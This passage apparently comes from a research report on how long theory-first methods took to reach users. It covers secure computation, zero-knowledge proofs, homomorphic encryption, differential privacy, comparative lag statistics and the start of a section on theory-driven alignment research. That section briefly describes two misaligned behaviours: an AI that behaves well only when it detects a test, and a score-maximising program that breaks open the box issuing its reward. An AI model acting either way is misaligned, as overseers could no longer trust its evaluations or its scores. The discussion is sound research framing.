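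The quantum-resistant upgrade has been faster than this in some places and slower in others. The design that became ML-KEM dates from 2017 and reached Chrome's users seven years later, partly because browsers update themselves. A draft NIST timetable from 2024 would allow the older public-key methods until 2035, 18 years after that design. Cars and industrial equipment may take longer because many connected devices cannot receive updates.

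## Cryptography that computes on secret data

Public-key encryption protects a message on its way to the recipient, but anyone who wants to use the contents normally has to decrypt them first. *Protecting cloud data the moment encryption stops* (Cerf, 2026) describes the same gap in cloud computing, where encryption protects stored or moving data but falls short when a program has to search or analyse it. Theorists have found four ways to get useful answers from data while keeping it secret. Secure multi-party computation, zero-knowledge proofs and fully homomorphic encryption took between 12 and 31 years to reach users in their general form. Differential privacy took about two years, largely because it needs almost no computing power.

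### A sugar beet auction without an auctioneer

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing how much either has. In secure multi-party computation, the general version of this problem, several people compute a result from their private numbers, and nobody learns anything except the result. By 1988 theorists had proved that this is possible for any calculation a computer can do.

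One method splits each number into random-looking shares and gives each share to a different server. Suppose one farmer wants to buy 50 tons of something and another wants 30. Each picks two random numbers below 1,000, then chooses a third so that all three add up to the bid (mod 1,000):

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum (mod 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer's shares | 731 | 604 | 715 | 50 |
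| Second farmer's shares | 288 | 917 | 825 | 30 |
| Each server's total | 19 | 521 | 540 | 80 |

The servers publish only their totals, which show that the farmers want 80 tons between them. Adding therefore takes almost no work. To multiply or compare secret numbers, the servers have to exchange messages at every step, which made larger calculations slow. In 2004, a research system called Fairplay ran small programs this way on ordinary computers.

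The first large user was the Danish sugar industry. Several thousand farmers held contracts to deliver beets to Danisco, the country's only sugar producer, and the industry needed to move contracts to the farms where they were most profitable. It chose a double auction, which sets the price that brings the amount buyers want closest to the amount sellers offer. In an example from ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, that price is 199 kroner, at which farmers want to buy 2,349 tons and sell 2,057.

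If Danisco had collected the bids, it could have seen how profitable each farm was and used that information when it next negotiated with the farmers. Partisia's *World's first commercial use of multi party computation*, an account by the company that grew out of the project, adds that Danisco wanted some control itself, because contracts could serve as security for farmers' debts to it. Having a consulting firm collect the bids would have created a single point of failure. So Danisco, the growers' association and the research project each ran one server. No server could read a bid by itself, though any two working together could have.

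About 1,200 farmers took part in the auction in January 2008, and *Secure MPC goes live* describes it as the first large-scale practical application of the technique. The computation took around half an hour, which hardly matters for an annual auction.

Trusted third parties still run nearly all other auctions, stock exchanges and payment systems. They are fast, regulators can inspect them, and customers can sue them if they leak data. Multi-party computation has done best where one leak would be disastrous and hard to undo. For example, companies that hold cryptocurrency for clients often use it to split the keys that authorise payments.

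### Proving something without revealing it

In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer whose secret number is 10 could prove to a bank that she knows a number whose square is 23 (mod 77), without revealing that it is 10.

1. She picks a random number, 6, and sends the bank its square, 36.
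2. The bank tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for her random number or for her random number times the secret.
3. If the bank asks for the random number, she sends 6, and the bank checks that 6² = 36. If it asks for the product, she sends 60, and the bank checks that 60² and 36 × 23 are equal (mod 77). Both are 58.

An impostor who guesses the question in advance can prepare an answer, but preparing answers to both possible questions would require a square root of 23. The impostor therefore has a ½ chance of passing each round, and a less than one in a million chance of passing 20. The bank learns nothing it could use, because it could have written a convincing record of the exchange by itself, by choosing each question and answer first and working backwards. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, finding the secret is as hard as factoring that modulus.

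Proofs this simple took little computation, and pay-television decoders used a similar one to check customers' smart cards from about 1990. Proving that a whole computation was correct took far more. Researchers demonstrated a reasonably practical system, Pinocchio, in 2013, and the cryptocurrency Zcash launched in October 2016. A Zcash payment can include a proof that the payer owns the coins and hasn't already spent them, without revealing the payer, the recipient or the amount. The proof was less than 300 bytes and other computers could check it in milliseconds, but creating it took about 40 seconds and more than three gigabytes of memory. A redesign in 2018 reduced that to a few seconds and about 40 megabytes, little enough to run on a phone.

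The redesign also removed a serious mistake. Earlier that year Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, had noticed that the published method for setting up the proofs revealed unnecessary numbers. Anyone who understood their significance could have used them to create unlimited counterfeit coins. As with OAEP, specialists had relied for years on a flawed security argument.

Zero-knowledge proofs are now common in cryptocurrency systems and have started to be used elsewhere. In 2025 Google added them to its digital wallet to let people prove they are over a certain age without giving a name or birth date. Most online age checks still rely on a trusted third party, a company that looks at a face or an identity document.

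### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Multiplying two RSA-encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their product, so an attacker could turn an encrypted 4 into an encrypted 8 by multiplying it by an encrypted 2. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos saw a use for this property. If a scheme allowed both addition and multiplication, a computer could carry out any calculation on data it couldn't read and send back an encrypted answer. Cryptographers call this fully homomorphic encryption. According to *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Gentry and Halevi, 2010), every attempt to build it turned out to be insecure until Craig Gentry published the first plausible construction in 2009.

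A simpler scheme, which Gentry and three colleagues published in 2010, illustrates the difficulty. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the key's owner adds it to a small even number and a multiple of the key. To decrypt, the owner divides the result by the key and takes the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

- 712 is an encryption of 1, because 712 = 7 × 101 + 5.
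- 411 is another encryption of 1, because 411 = 4 × 101 + 7.
- Their product, 292,632, leaves a remainder of 5 × 7 = 35. That is odd, so it decrypts correctly to 1.
- Multiplying by 712 again should give 1. But 35 × 5 = 175, which is larger than the key, so the remainder is 74 and the result decrypts to 0.

The small remainder, called noise, grows with every multiplication, and once it is too large the answer is wrong. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, works because decryption is itself a calculation. The owner gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server runs the decryption procedure on the noisy number in encrypted form, without seeing the key or the bit. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, with noise only from the decryption procedure. If the scheme can run its own decryption and at least one more operation before the noise gets too large, it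 can keep computing indefinitely.

### From half an hour to a millisecond

The first people to try implementing Gentry's scheme, in 2010, could not get it to work. Gentry and Halevi report that this version would have needed lattices (grids of points) in about 130 million dimensions, but its developers could not generate keys for more than 2,048. Gentry and Halevi got the scheme to run by simplifying its decryption procedure, but bootstrapping was very slow. At their largest setting, refreshing one bit took 30 minutes and the public key was 2.3 gigabytes.

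| Year | System | Hardware | Time for one bootstrapping | Values refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Gentry and Halevi | One processor | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 2014 | HElib | Ordinary computer | About 6 minutes | About 1,000 |
| 2015 | FHEW | Personal computer | About 0.5 seconds | 1 |
| 2016 | TFHE | Personal computer | Under 0.1 seconds | 1 |
| 2026 | TFHE-rs | Data-centre graphics processor | 0.0008 seconds | 1 |
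| 2026 | CKKS, a scheme that packs many values together | Consumer graphics card | 0.005 seconds | 16,384 |

The figures for 2026 come from *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026). A graphics card isn't essential, since Köstler and Guimarães (2026), in *TUTTI*, refreshed a single number in 2.4 milliseconds on a laptop.

Most of the early improvement came from better mathematics. The time to refresh one bit fell by a factor of 3,600 between 2010 and 2015, while processors became perhaps two or three times faster. The comparison is rough, because the schemes and their security assumptions differ. Ducas and Micciancio, in *FHEW*, point out that HElib's six minutes covered far more work, and estimate that HElib took about as long per bit operation as their own scheme. They showed that a single step could be quick, which matters to anyone waiting for an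 answer. Graphics processors contributed more to the later gains.

Part of the speed comes from structured lattices, whose regular pattern allows much faster arithmetic but might also help an attacker. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, discovered using AI, on certain structured lattices. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system now in use, and that the best attacks by ordinary computers have not improved. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a stake in this conclusion.

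Consumer products began using homomorphic encryption before bootstrapping was fast. Microsoft's Edge browser adopted it in 2021 to check whether customers' passwords had leaked, without revealing the passwords to Microsoft. Apple added it to the iPhone in 2024 to identify callers and recognise landmarks in photographs. These products do short, fixed calculations that finish before the noise becomes a problem, so they don't need bootstrapping.

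Larger uses are still at an early stage. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes Google software that converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data, and gives four small machine-learning models as examples. In June 2026 the company Niobium opened a cloud service with dedicated hardware to its first outside developers (Salivio, 2026, *Niobium opens developer partner programme for The Fog*). Even the graphics card in the last row of the table processes only about 3 million encrypted bits a second. One ordinary processor core, working on 64 unencrypted bits at a time three billion times a second, processes about 60,000 times as many.

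For that reason, companies that want to process secrets in the cloud mostly use secure hardware. The chip decrypts the data inside a protected area that the cloud company's software can't read, and runs the program there at close to normal speed. Customers have to trust the chipmaker and the design, and researchers keep finding ways to break the protection. In October 2025, one team published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so many customers accept the risk in exchange for the speed.

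### Adding noise to a count

Statistical agencies have a different problem, because they want to publish their results. Rounding the figures often hides information about individuals, but it doesn't guarantee their privacy. Suppose an agency reports the number of people on a street who have a certain illness, rounded to the nearest 5. A neighbour knows whether everyone on the street has the illness except for one person, and 37 of the others do. If the published figure is 35, that person doesn't have the illness, and if it is 40, they do.

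Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published in 2006, gives a guarantee by adding random noise. For any result the agency might publish,

probability of the result with your data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without your data

and the same has to hold with "with" and "without" swapped. The agency chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. One person can change a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise x with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). If ε is 0.5, the noise is 2 on average, ignoring its sign, and exceeds 6 only about 5 per cent of the time.

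Suppose the true count is 38 with your data and 37 without it, and the agency publishes 40. That result is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if you are ill as if you are not. A neighbour who thought you had a 50 per cent chance of being ill should now put it at 62 per cent. No published figure can raise the estimate above that, even if the neighbour knows everything about everybody else.

A computer needs only one random number and one logarithm to generate the noise. The main drawback is lost accuracy. An error of 6 is serious in a count of 38 but trivial in a count of 38,000. The agency also can't answer unlimited questions, because the values of ε add up. After ten such answers about the same people, the total is 5, and e⁵ is about 148.

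### The census adopts differential privacy, then abandons it

Dwork and Smith recall in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* that when they began work in the summer of 2002, they pictured the US Census Bureau as the typical user. In 2008, two years after differential privacy was published and six years after the research began, the Bureau used it in OnTheMap, a website that shows where people live and work. In a text republished by The Living Library, the Bureau says that it was the first organisation to use the method, and that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Uber followed. The method still needed adapting. *Privacy*, a 2008 paper on the technique behind the website, found that some existing definitions of privacy did not suit the data.

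The 2020 census was a much larger test. The Bureau's earlier precautions had included swapping some households' records between areas. Data & Society (2019) reports that the Bureau's researchers had found they could reconstruct individual records from published tables and identify a sizeable number of people. Some demographers replied that the reconstruction was not much better than guessing. The Bureau went ahead with differential privacy, but to keep the tables accurate it set the total ε for the main redistricting data at 19.61. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the formal worst-case guarantee was very weak, although the noise probably still made realistic attacks harder.

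In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to any statistics they publish. They must use coarser categories and rounding, or withhold figures as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Existing products stay as they are, and the Bureau plans to show a trial version of its 2030 census methods in mid-2027.

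A critique on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog points out that the ban covers record swapping, which the Bureau had used since 1990, as well as differential privacy. It also argues that rounding and withholding figures fail for small areas and industries. The Association of Public Data Users predicts less privacy, less usable data or both, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which had been about to start adding noise to its data, is more positive. It says that grouping and rounding let it publish more data, presumably more than withholding figures would.

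The best-known user of differential privacy has therefore returned to ordinary anonymisation. Most other organisations never stopped using it, since hospitals and companies that share data usually just remove names and make some details less precise. Technology companies still use differential privacy to collect statistics from phones and browsers, where few people outside the company depend on an exact count.

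### How much of the delay was cost

| Programme | Statement | Demonstration | First deployment | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | 1982 | 2004 | 2008 | No | 26 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 2013 | 2016, perhaps 1990 for smart cards | In cryptocurrency | 31 years, perhaps 5 |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 2009 | 2010 | 2021, perhaps earlier | No | Up to 12 years |
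| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 | Partly | 2 years |

Homomorphic encryption took 43 years to reach deployment if we count from 1978, but Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos only posed the problem that year. Nobody had a secure method for the next 31 years, so faster computers would not have helped. After 2009, the main obstacle was clearly the amount of computation required, and theorists themselves eliminated much of it.

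Whether the computation is practical also depends on the task. A zero-knowledge proof about one secret number was practical on a smart card about 25 years before a proof about a whole payment was practical on a desktop computer. The beet farmers could wait half an hour for a price. A password check needs so few multiplications that Microsoft could offer it while general computation on encrypted data was still far too slow to sell.

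## The delays compared with each other and with larger studies

Differential privacy had users two years after its founding paper, while verified kernels and compilers for general use took 47 years. The median across 20 theory-first methods is 17.5 years. Several larger studies of how long research takes to reach use give similar figures, but they use different start and end points, so part of the agreement is coincidence.

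### Twenty lags compared

The table covers every theory-first method with a known date of first deployment from the seven programmes and the coding-theory example. Where the record gives only a decade or part of one, the calculations use the middle year. In the last column, "merged" means people use the method and its rival together, and "ahead" means the method has some users but most people still choose the rival.

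| Method | Statement | Demonstration | First deployment | Routine use | Lag (years) | Empirical rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 | Partly | 2 | Ahead |
| Kalman filter | 1960 | 1962, in simulation | 1968 | About 1970 | 8 | Merged |
| Viterbi's algorithm | 1967 | Not dated | About 1975 | Not dated | 8 | None identified |
| Relational databases | 1970 | 1978 | 1979 | 1990 | 9 | Lost |
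| Sequential decoding | Late 1950s | Not dated | 1968 | Never | About 10 | None identified |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 2009 | 2010 | 2021 | No | 12 | Ahead |
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1980s | 1989 | Late 1990s | 13 | Lost |
| Security proofs for encryption | 1982 | About 1997 | About 1997 | 2018, in TLS | 15 | Lost |
| Statistical translation | 1988 | Early 1990s | About 2003 | 2007 | 15 | Won |
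| Reed–Solomon codes | 1960 | Not dated | 1977 | 1980s | 17 | None identified |
| Encryption from learning with errors | 2005 | 2016 | 2023 | About 2025 | 18 | Merged |
| Model checking in chips | 1981 | Early 1990s | 2000 | 2000s | 19 | Merged |
| Program proof in railways | 1967 | About 1988 | About 1988 | 2000s | 21 | Merged |
| Expert systems | 1958 | About 1970 | 1980 | 1980s | 22 | Won |
| Hidden Markov models in speech | 1966 | 1975 | 1990 | Late 1990s | 24 | Won |
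| Secure multi-party computation | 1982 | 2004 | 2008 | No | 26 | Ahead |
| Support vector machines | 1968 | 1992 | Late 1990s | About 2000 | 30 | Won |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 2013 | 2016 | In cryptocurrency | 31 | Ahead |
| Low-density parity-check codes | 1960 | 2004 | 2005 | About 2013 | 45 | Lost |
| Verified kernels and compilers | 1967 | 2009 | 2014 | No | 47 | Ahead |

Half of the lags fall between about 11 and 25 years. Doubtful dates make little difference to the median. Using the earliest plausible deployment dates for the Kalman filter, expert systems, public-key encryption and zero-knowledge proofs lowers it to 16 years. The lags for railway software and verified kernels both start from Floyd's 1967 paper, and dropping either one lowers the median to 17 years.

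Long delays also occur outside theory-first programmes. Neural networks took about 38 years to reach users, longer than 18 of the 20 lags in the table. The table leaves out methods that engineers used before anyone had a theory of them, such as the steam-engine governor.

| Stage | Methods with dates | Median (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to demonstration | 17 | 11 | 1 to 44 |
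| Demonstration to first deployment | 17 | 5 | 0 to 15 |
| First deployment to routine use | 13 | 8 | 2 to 21 |
| Statement to routine use | 13 | 25 | 10 to 53 |

About three-quarters of the time before first deployment passed before the demonstration, and the length of that stage also varied most. Once a method had worked at a realistic size, people outside the research group were relying on it within 15 years in every case, and within five in more than half. But the table contains only methods that reached users, and some systems with good demonstrations, such as MYCIN, were never deployed.

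Reaching users was also much easier than displacing a rival method. Of the 17 methods that had an identifiable rival, four beat it, four merged with it, and nine lost to it or are still behind. Two of the nine, hidden Markov models and statistical translation, led their fields for years before neural networks replaced them. The median lag was 14 years for the methods that beat their rivals and 24 for those that lost or are still behind. Slow programmes may have given their rivals more time to improve, but the groups are small, and differential privacy, which had the shortest lag, is still behind its rival.

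### Unfinished programmes and other starting points

Two censored cases have usable lower bounds. Goppa's algebraic-geometry codes had no practical application after 29 years, and Cyc had not met its main goals after 39. Both can be included in the median because their lower bounds are above it, and a median depends only on the order of the values near the middle. Adding them raises the median from 17.5 to 18.5 years. Cyc's owners sold some applications in the 1990s, and if those sales count as first deployment, the median returns to 17.5.

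Forgotten failures could affect the median far more. Adding ten programmes that were never deployed would raise it to about 28 years. With another 20, more than half of all theory-first programmes would have no deployment to date. Nobody has counted such failures, so 17.5 years is best read as the typical lag of programmes that succeeded well enough to leave a record.

The choice of starting date affects the measured delays more than the two known censored cases do. A delay could start when someone first proposed the goal, or only when people began or resumed work on the version that eventually reached users.

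| Start of the clock | Lags that change (years) | Median of all 20 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal of the idea or goal | Statistical translation 54, homomorphic encryption 43, learning with errors 27, public-key encryption 19, differential privacy 6 | 21.5 |
| Publication of the core method | None | 17.5 |
| Work on the version that reached users | Hidden Markov models 15, expert systems 15, parity-check codes 10, verified kernels 10, support vector machines 6, learning with errors 6 | 12.5 |

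All three medians describe the same 20 histories, but the individual lags change much more than the medians do. Verified kernels, for example, move from the slowest entry to the faster half of the table if their lag is counted from the seL4 project instead of Floyd's paper.

### What made some lags short

Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* argues that a delay should be counted only from the point when an invention is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. People still need time after that to have the idea, find money and help, and work through failures. On this view, a gap of more than a decade between Fleming's discovery of penicillin and a usable drug is normal. Two of the lags in the table also look less strange, since Gallager's codes had to wait for hardware and public-key encryption for online shops. A commenter on the essay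 objected that social context or cultural restrictions can explain any delay, which makes the model hard to disprove.

The amount of computation a method needs is the explanation that best separates the fast cases from the slow ones. For example, zero-knowledge proofs that needed little computation reached users about 26 years before those that needed a lot. But computation can't explain why program proof took 21 years to reach the railways. A person can prove Hoare's division program correct with a pencil, but skilled labour was scarce. Theorists can also reduce the computation needed themselves, as they did with homomorphic encryption.

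Demanding customers seem to affect where people first use a method more than how soon they use it. NASA, which could not tolerate failure, adopted the Kalman filter quickly, but relational databases spread almost as quickly among ordinary businesses, which could live with a slow query or an occasional crash. The Paris transport operator cared as much about safety as NASA did, yet its trains came two decades after the theory behind them.

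A complete specification helped Intel's engineers with arithmetic circuits. It helped little with Gallager's codes, even though their task, recovering the transmitted bits, was completely clear in 1960. DEC deployed XCON without a complete specification of a correct order.

Standards bodies can act quickly once they have chosen a method. The DVB Project selected a parity-check code in 2003, and two years later viewers were receiving broadcasts that used it. But a standard can also favour a competing method. CODASYL's 1971 database standard supported the network approach, and relational products beat it anyway. Web encryption kept using its old, unproven padding for about 20 years after a published standard recommended replacing it.

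The last common explanation is that the existing product was good enough. That fits secure multi-party computation, which has barely displaced trusted third parties, but not relational databases, since IBM's IMS also worked well and still lost most of its market. The explanation is also weak because people usually decide whether the old product was good enough after seeing whether it survived.

The Kalman filter, relational databases and differential privacy all ran on computers that customers already owned or were about to have, and all solved a problem that somebody already had. Most of the slowest methods lacked at least one of these advantages for decades. This pattern fits the table well, but it comes from the same 20 cases that it explains, so it needs testing on others.

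### Redwine and Riddle's software study

Redwine and Riddle's 1985 study, which found an average of 17 years, is the closest match among the larger studies because they followed whole technologies instead of counting papers. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes their six phases: basic research, concept formulation, development, use by the developers, use by outsiders, and popularisation.

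Accounts of the study differ on what the 17 years cover. Pfleeger measures from concept formulation to the point where popularisation could begin, whereas Locklear describes the longest case as running from basic research to popularisation, a longer period. Pfleeger's end point falls between first deployment and routine use, so the comparable figure for the theory-first methods is between 17.5 and 25 years. Redwine and Riddle's technologies therefore probably took a little less time. Many of them had no mathematical theory to turn into a product. They included Unix, the programming system Smalltalk-80 and an Air Force regulation on buying software, and Pfleeger criticises the study for defining "technology" so loosely.

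The study also had unfinished cases, since by Locklear's account only six of its 14 technologies had reached popularisation by 1985. Formal verification and knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems, were among the other eight. If the average covers only the six finished cases, it is too low.

Those two technologies also show how much a technology's stage depends on who classifies it. Redwine and Riddle put knowledge-based systems in the fourth phase, before use by outsiders, although DEC had been configuring orders with XCON since 1980. They put verification in the next phase, although the Paris trains came three years later. Going by the dates in the table, knowledge-based systems would be the more advanced of the two.

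Redwine and Riddle thought it virtually pointless to promote a technology without certain conditions, including a clearly recognised need, committed managers and training with plenty of examples. They also found that adoption was almost instantaneous where there was already a strong unmet demand. This happened with encryption when online shops needed it, whereas MYCIN lacked a clearly recognised need. Redwine and Riddle cautioned that they had too few cases to establish a normal time, and thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

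### From science to technology to the rest of the world

Economists have measured the delay across much larger parts of science. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, settles on about 20 years from a basic discovery to its effect on technology in rich countries. The evidence for that figure comes from comparing changes in research funding with later changes in the productivity of related industries, and from patents' citations to scientific papers.

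Clancy then adds 54 years for the technology to reach the average person in the world, for a total of 74. The 54 is a compromise between two estimates. Average world income trails that of the countries that lead in science by about 60 years, and world life expectancy trails theirs by about 48. For example, world life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019, a level the United States had reached in 1976. These gaps reflect everything that keeps countries poor or unhealthy, so they are a rough guide to how technology spreads. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whom Clancy cites, studied the spread more directly and found an average of 44 years across a set of major technologies. Only Clancy's first 20 years are comparable to the lags in the table, because a theory-first method counts as deployed once one outside group uses it.

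The roboticist Brooks bases his time scales on experience, not a sample. He estimates 10 to 20 years for a new idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, at least another 20 for finished software to spread widely, and more than 50 for a technology to reshape the economy. The median of 11 years from statement to demonstration is at the lower end of his first range. His examples include self-driving cars. He first saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, first rode in one in 2012, and still considers their numbers tiny compared with all the cars in San Francisco.

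### Patents that cite papers

Inventors have to disclose earlier work related to their patents, which gives researchers millions of dated links from papers to inventions. In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the human–computer interaction papers cited in patents were 10.5 years old on average. The average was 10 years for computer vision papers, 13 for language processing papers and 17 for papers from two general AI conferences.

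A patent is only one step towards a product, and most papers are never cited in one. Cao and colleagues found that patents had cited 20 per cent of the interaction papers and 5 per cent of the AI papers, so the 17-year average leaves out 95 per cent of the AI papers. Patents were also less likely to cite theoretical work than papers about new systems. According to *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), an earlier study of 4.8 million American patents found that mathematics was the field furthest removed from patents. That study measured distance in citation steps, not years, but its finding is a reason to expect theory-first programmes to be slower than science in general.

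That study, by Ahmadpoor and Jones, had fairly encouraging results for science as a whole. Kellogg Insight reports that 80 per cent of papers cited at least once were linked to a later patent, often through a chain of other papers, and that discoveries prove useful in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, looked at papers with a history like Gallager's. Other scientists cited them at most once a year for ten years, and then at least five times a year for the next ten. Patents had cited 16 per cent of these papers in physics and 29 per cent in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4 per cent of papers in general. The first patent came after 13.7 years on average in physics and 11.8 in engineering and computer science. Long neglect did not mean that a paper was useless, though van Raan could only include papers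 that scientists had eventually rediscovered.

Studies that measure the lag differently can find much shorter ones. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, found that ideas took about three years to pass between universities. They counted citations between scientific papers and reported the most common lag instead of the average, which a few very old citations can raise. Septiandri and colleagues found that papers on responsible AI took about one year to appear in public code repositories and up to eight years to appear in patents. The papers they studied dated from 2015 to 2022, so they could hardly have found a longer delay.

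### Waiting for an invention to become possible

In 2026 the writer Brian Potter examined an earlier delay, between when an invention could first have been made and when it was. He asked the AI model Claude to estimate the first date for each of a list of major inventions, then compared its answers with the real dates. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* gives the aeroplane as an example. Engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which made powered flight feasible by the late 1880s, but the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903.

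Claude gave dates for 166 inventions. According to excerpts in the blog (Roughly) Daily, more than half appeared within about ten years of becoming straightforward to make, and 90 per cent within 50 years. Eighteen per cent took over a century, counting from the earliest date at which they were plausible. Medical inventions had the longest delays and electronic ones the shortest. The missing prerequisite was far more often a technology, such as a light engine, than a scientific theory.

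Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess and is not certain they are accurate. Claude also knew how each invention had turned out, which could have led it to treat whatever came just before the invention as essential. The results still fit the roughly ten years that Gallager's codes took to reach deployment after their rediscovery.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
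|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | Invention becomes straightforward to make | Somebody invents it | About 10 or less for over half |
| Brooks | New idea | Solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 |
| Redwine and Riddle | Formulated concept | Ready to spread | 17 on average |
| Clancy | Basic discovery | Effect on technology in rich countries | About 20 |
| Cao and colleagues | Paper | Patent that cites it | 10 to 17 on average, by field |
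| van Raan | Neglected paper | First patent that cites it | 11.8 to 13.7 on average, by field |
| Brooks | Finished software product | Mass adoption | 20 or more |
| Clancy | Technology in rich countries | Average person in the world | About 54 |

An average of these numbers would not describe any real delay, because some of the periods are consecutive, others overlap, and Potter's may end before a product exists. The studies also weight their data differently. Redwine and Riddle gave each technology equal weight, whereas a patent study counts a paper once for each patent that cites it and so leaves out uncited papers.

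Adding the periods together is only slightly better. Clancy can reasonably add 20 and 54 years for science as a whole, but an individual technology may be slow at one stage and fast at the next. Low-density parity-check codes took 44 years to reach a demonstration and one more to reach viewers, while homomorphic encryption was demonstrated after one year but took 11 more to reach customers.

Of the larger studies, only Redwine and Riddle's (17 years) and Clancy's (20 years) cover roughly the same period, so they are the safest comparison. Both figures are close to the table's 17.5 years. They support a typical lag of 15 to 20 years for work that succeeds, but they are a poor guide to any single programme.

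### Have lags been shrinking?

Whether delays have grown or shrunk depends on how they are measured. Cao and colleagues report that the typical age of the interaction papers that patents cite rose from about five years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. For science as a whole, they cite a rise from about eight years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* finds that the increase in clean energy was smaller, from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. Van Raan, by contrast, found that the wait for a first patent was about five years shorter for papers from the early 1990s than for those from the early 1980s.

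Each method has a built-in bias. Cao and colleagues traced patents back to papers, using a collection of papers that began in 1980. A patent from 1989 could cite papers in the collection that were at most nine years old, while one from 2014 could cite a paper 34 years old. Van Raan traced papers forward to patents, using patent records that ended around 2013. Those records could show a lag of up to 33 years for a paper from 1980, but only 19 for one from 1994. At least part of both trends would have appeared even if the actual lags had not changed.

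Potter's waiting times also fell, and 29 of the 30 longest were for inventions made before 1900. Some of that is unavoidable too, because the wait for an invention that needs a part from the 1930s can't have begun in antiquity. Clancy finds mixed evidence on worldwide spread. New technologies now reach other countries sooner, but may take longer to become common there. When a reader suggested that cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake in all his examples.

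The 20 theory-first methods are weak evidence that delays have become shorter. A fair comparison gives old and new theories the same amount of time to reach users. Five of the 11 methods published by 1970 reached users within 20 years, compared with seven of the nine published since then. If publication date made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer group would occur by chance about one time in six. Recent failures may also be missing from the sample because nobody has yet written their history.

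None of these samples covers the period since AI began doing much of the engineering. The patent studies use records that end by 2022, and Potter's list of inventions stops around 1970. The xv6 proof suggests that the part of a lag spent on expert labour can now shrink very quickly. Customer adoption may not speed up as much, since even a system that has been proved correct may need a long trial like the one Amazon gave its authorisation engine.

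## Alignment research programmes that start from theory

No theory-driven alignment agenda has yet produced a method that AI developers rely on, so each is still a censored case, as Gallager's codes were in 1990. Most companies align their models by training them on examples and feedback and then testing them. Theorists worry that this approach will stop working on systems much more capable than people, partly because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

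### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

The best-known argument for starting from theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In 2015 MIRI explained that it chose research problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if we had unlimited computing power.

Nobody knows how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even if it ran on a computer the size of Jupiter connected to robotic factories. With unlimited computing power, a program could try every possible theory of its surroundings, keep those that fit its observations, and choose the actions they predict will earn the highest score. This works if the program can't tamper with the source of the score. If it can reach the box that issues the score, breaking the box open may be the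 surest way to a high score. To pursue diamond itself, the program would have to identify carbon atoms within its own theories, and keep identifying them after it discovered that atoms are made of smaller particles.

According to *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on this method, people who can't describe a solution even for an impossibly large computer are confused about what work needs doing. The essay gives the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he based this partly on the belief that no machine could play chess, because no move follows inevitably from the one before. Better gears would not have helped Poe build a chess machine, because he lacked the idea of searching through possible moves.

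MIRI also cited past successes of theoretical work. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before electronic computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability the foundations that AI researchers now use. However, MIRI did not count the theories that led nowhere.

### From Shannon's paper to Deep Blue

Chess is the main example of how the method should work. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a machine that would play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million sequences a second would take more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

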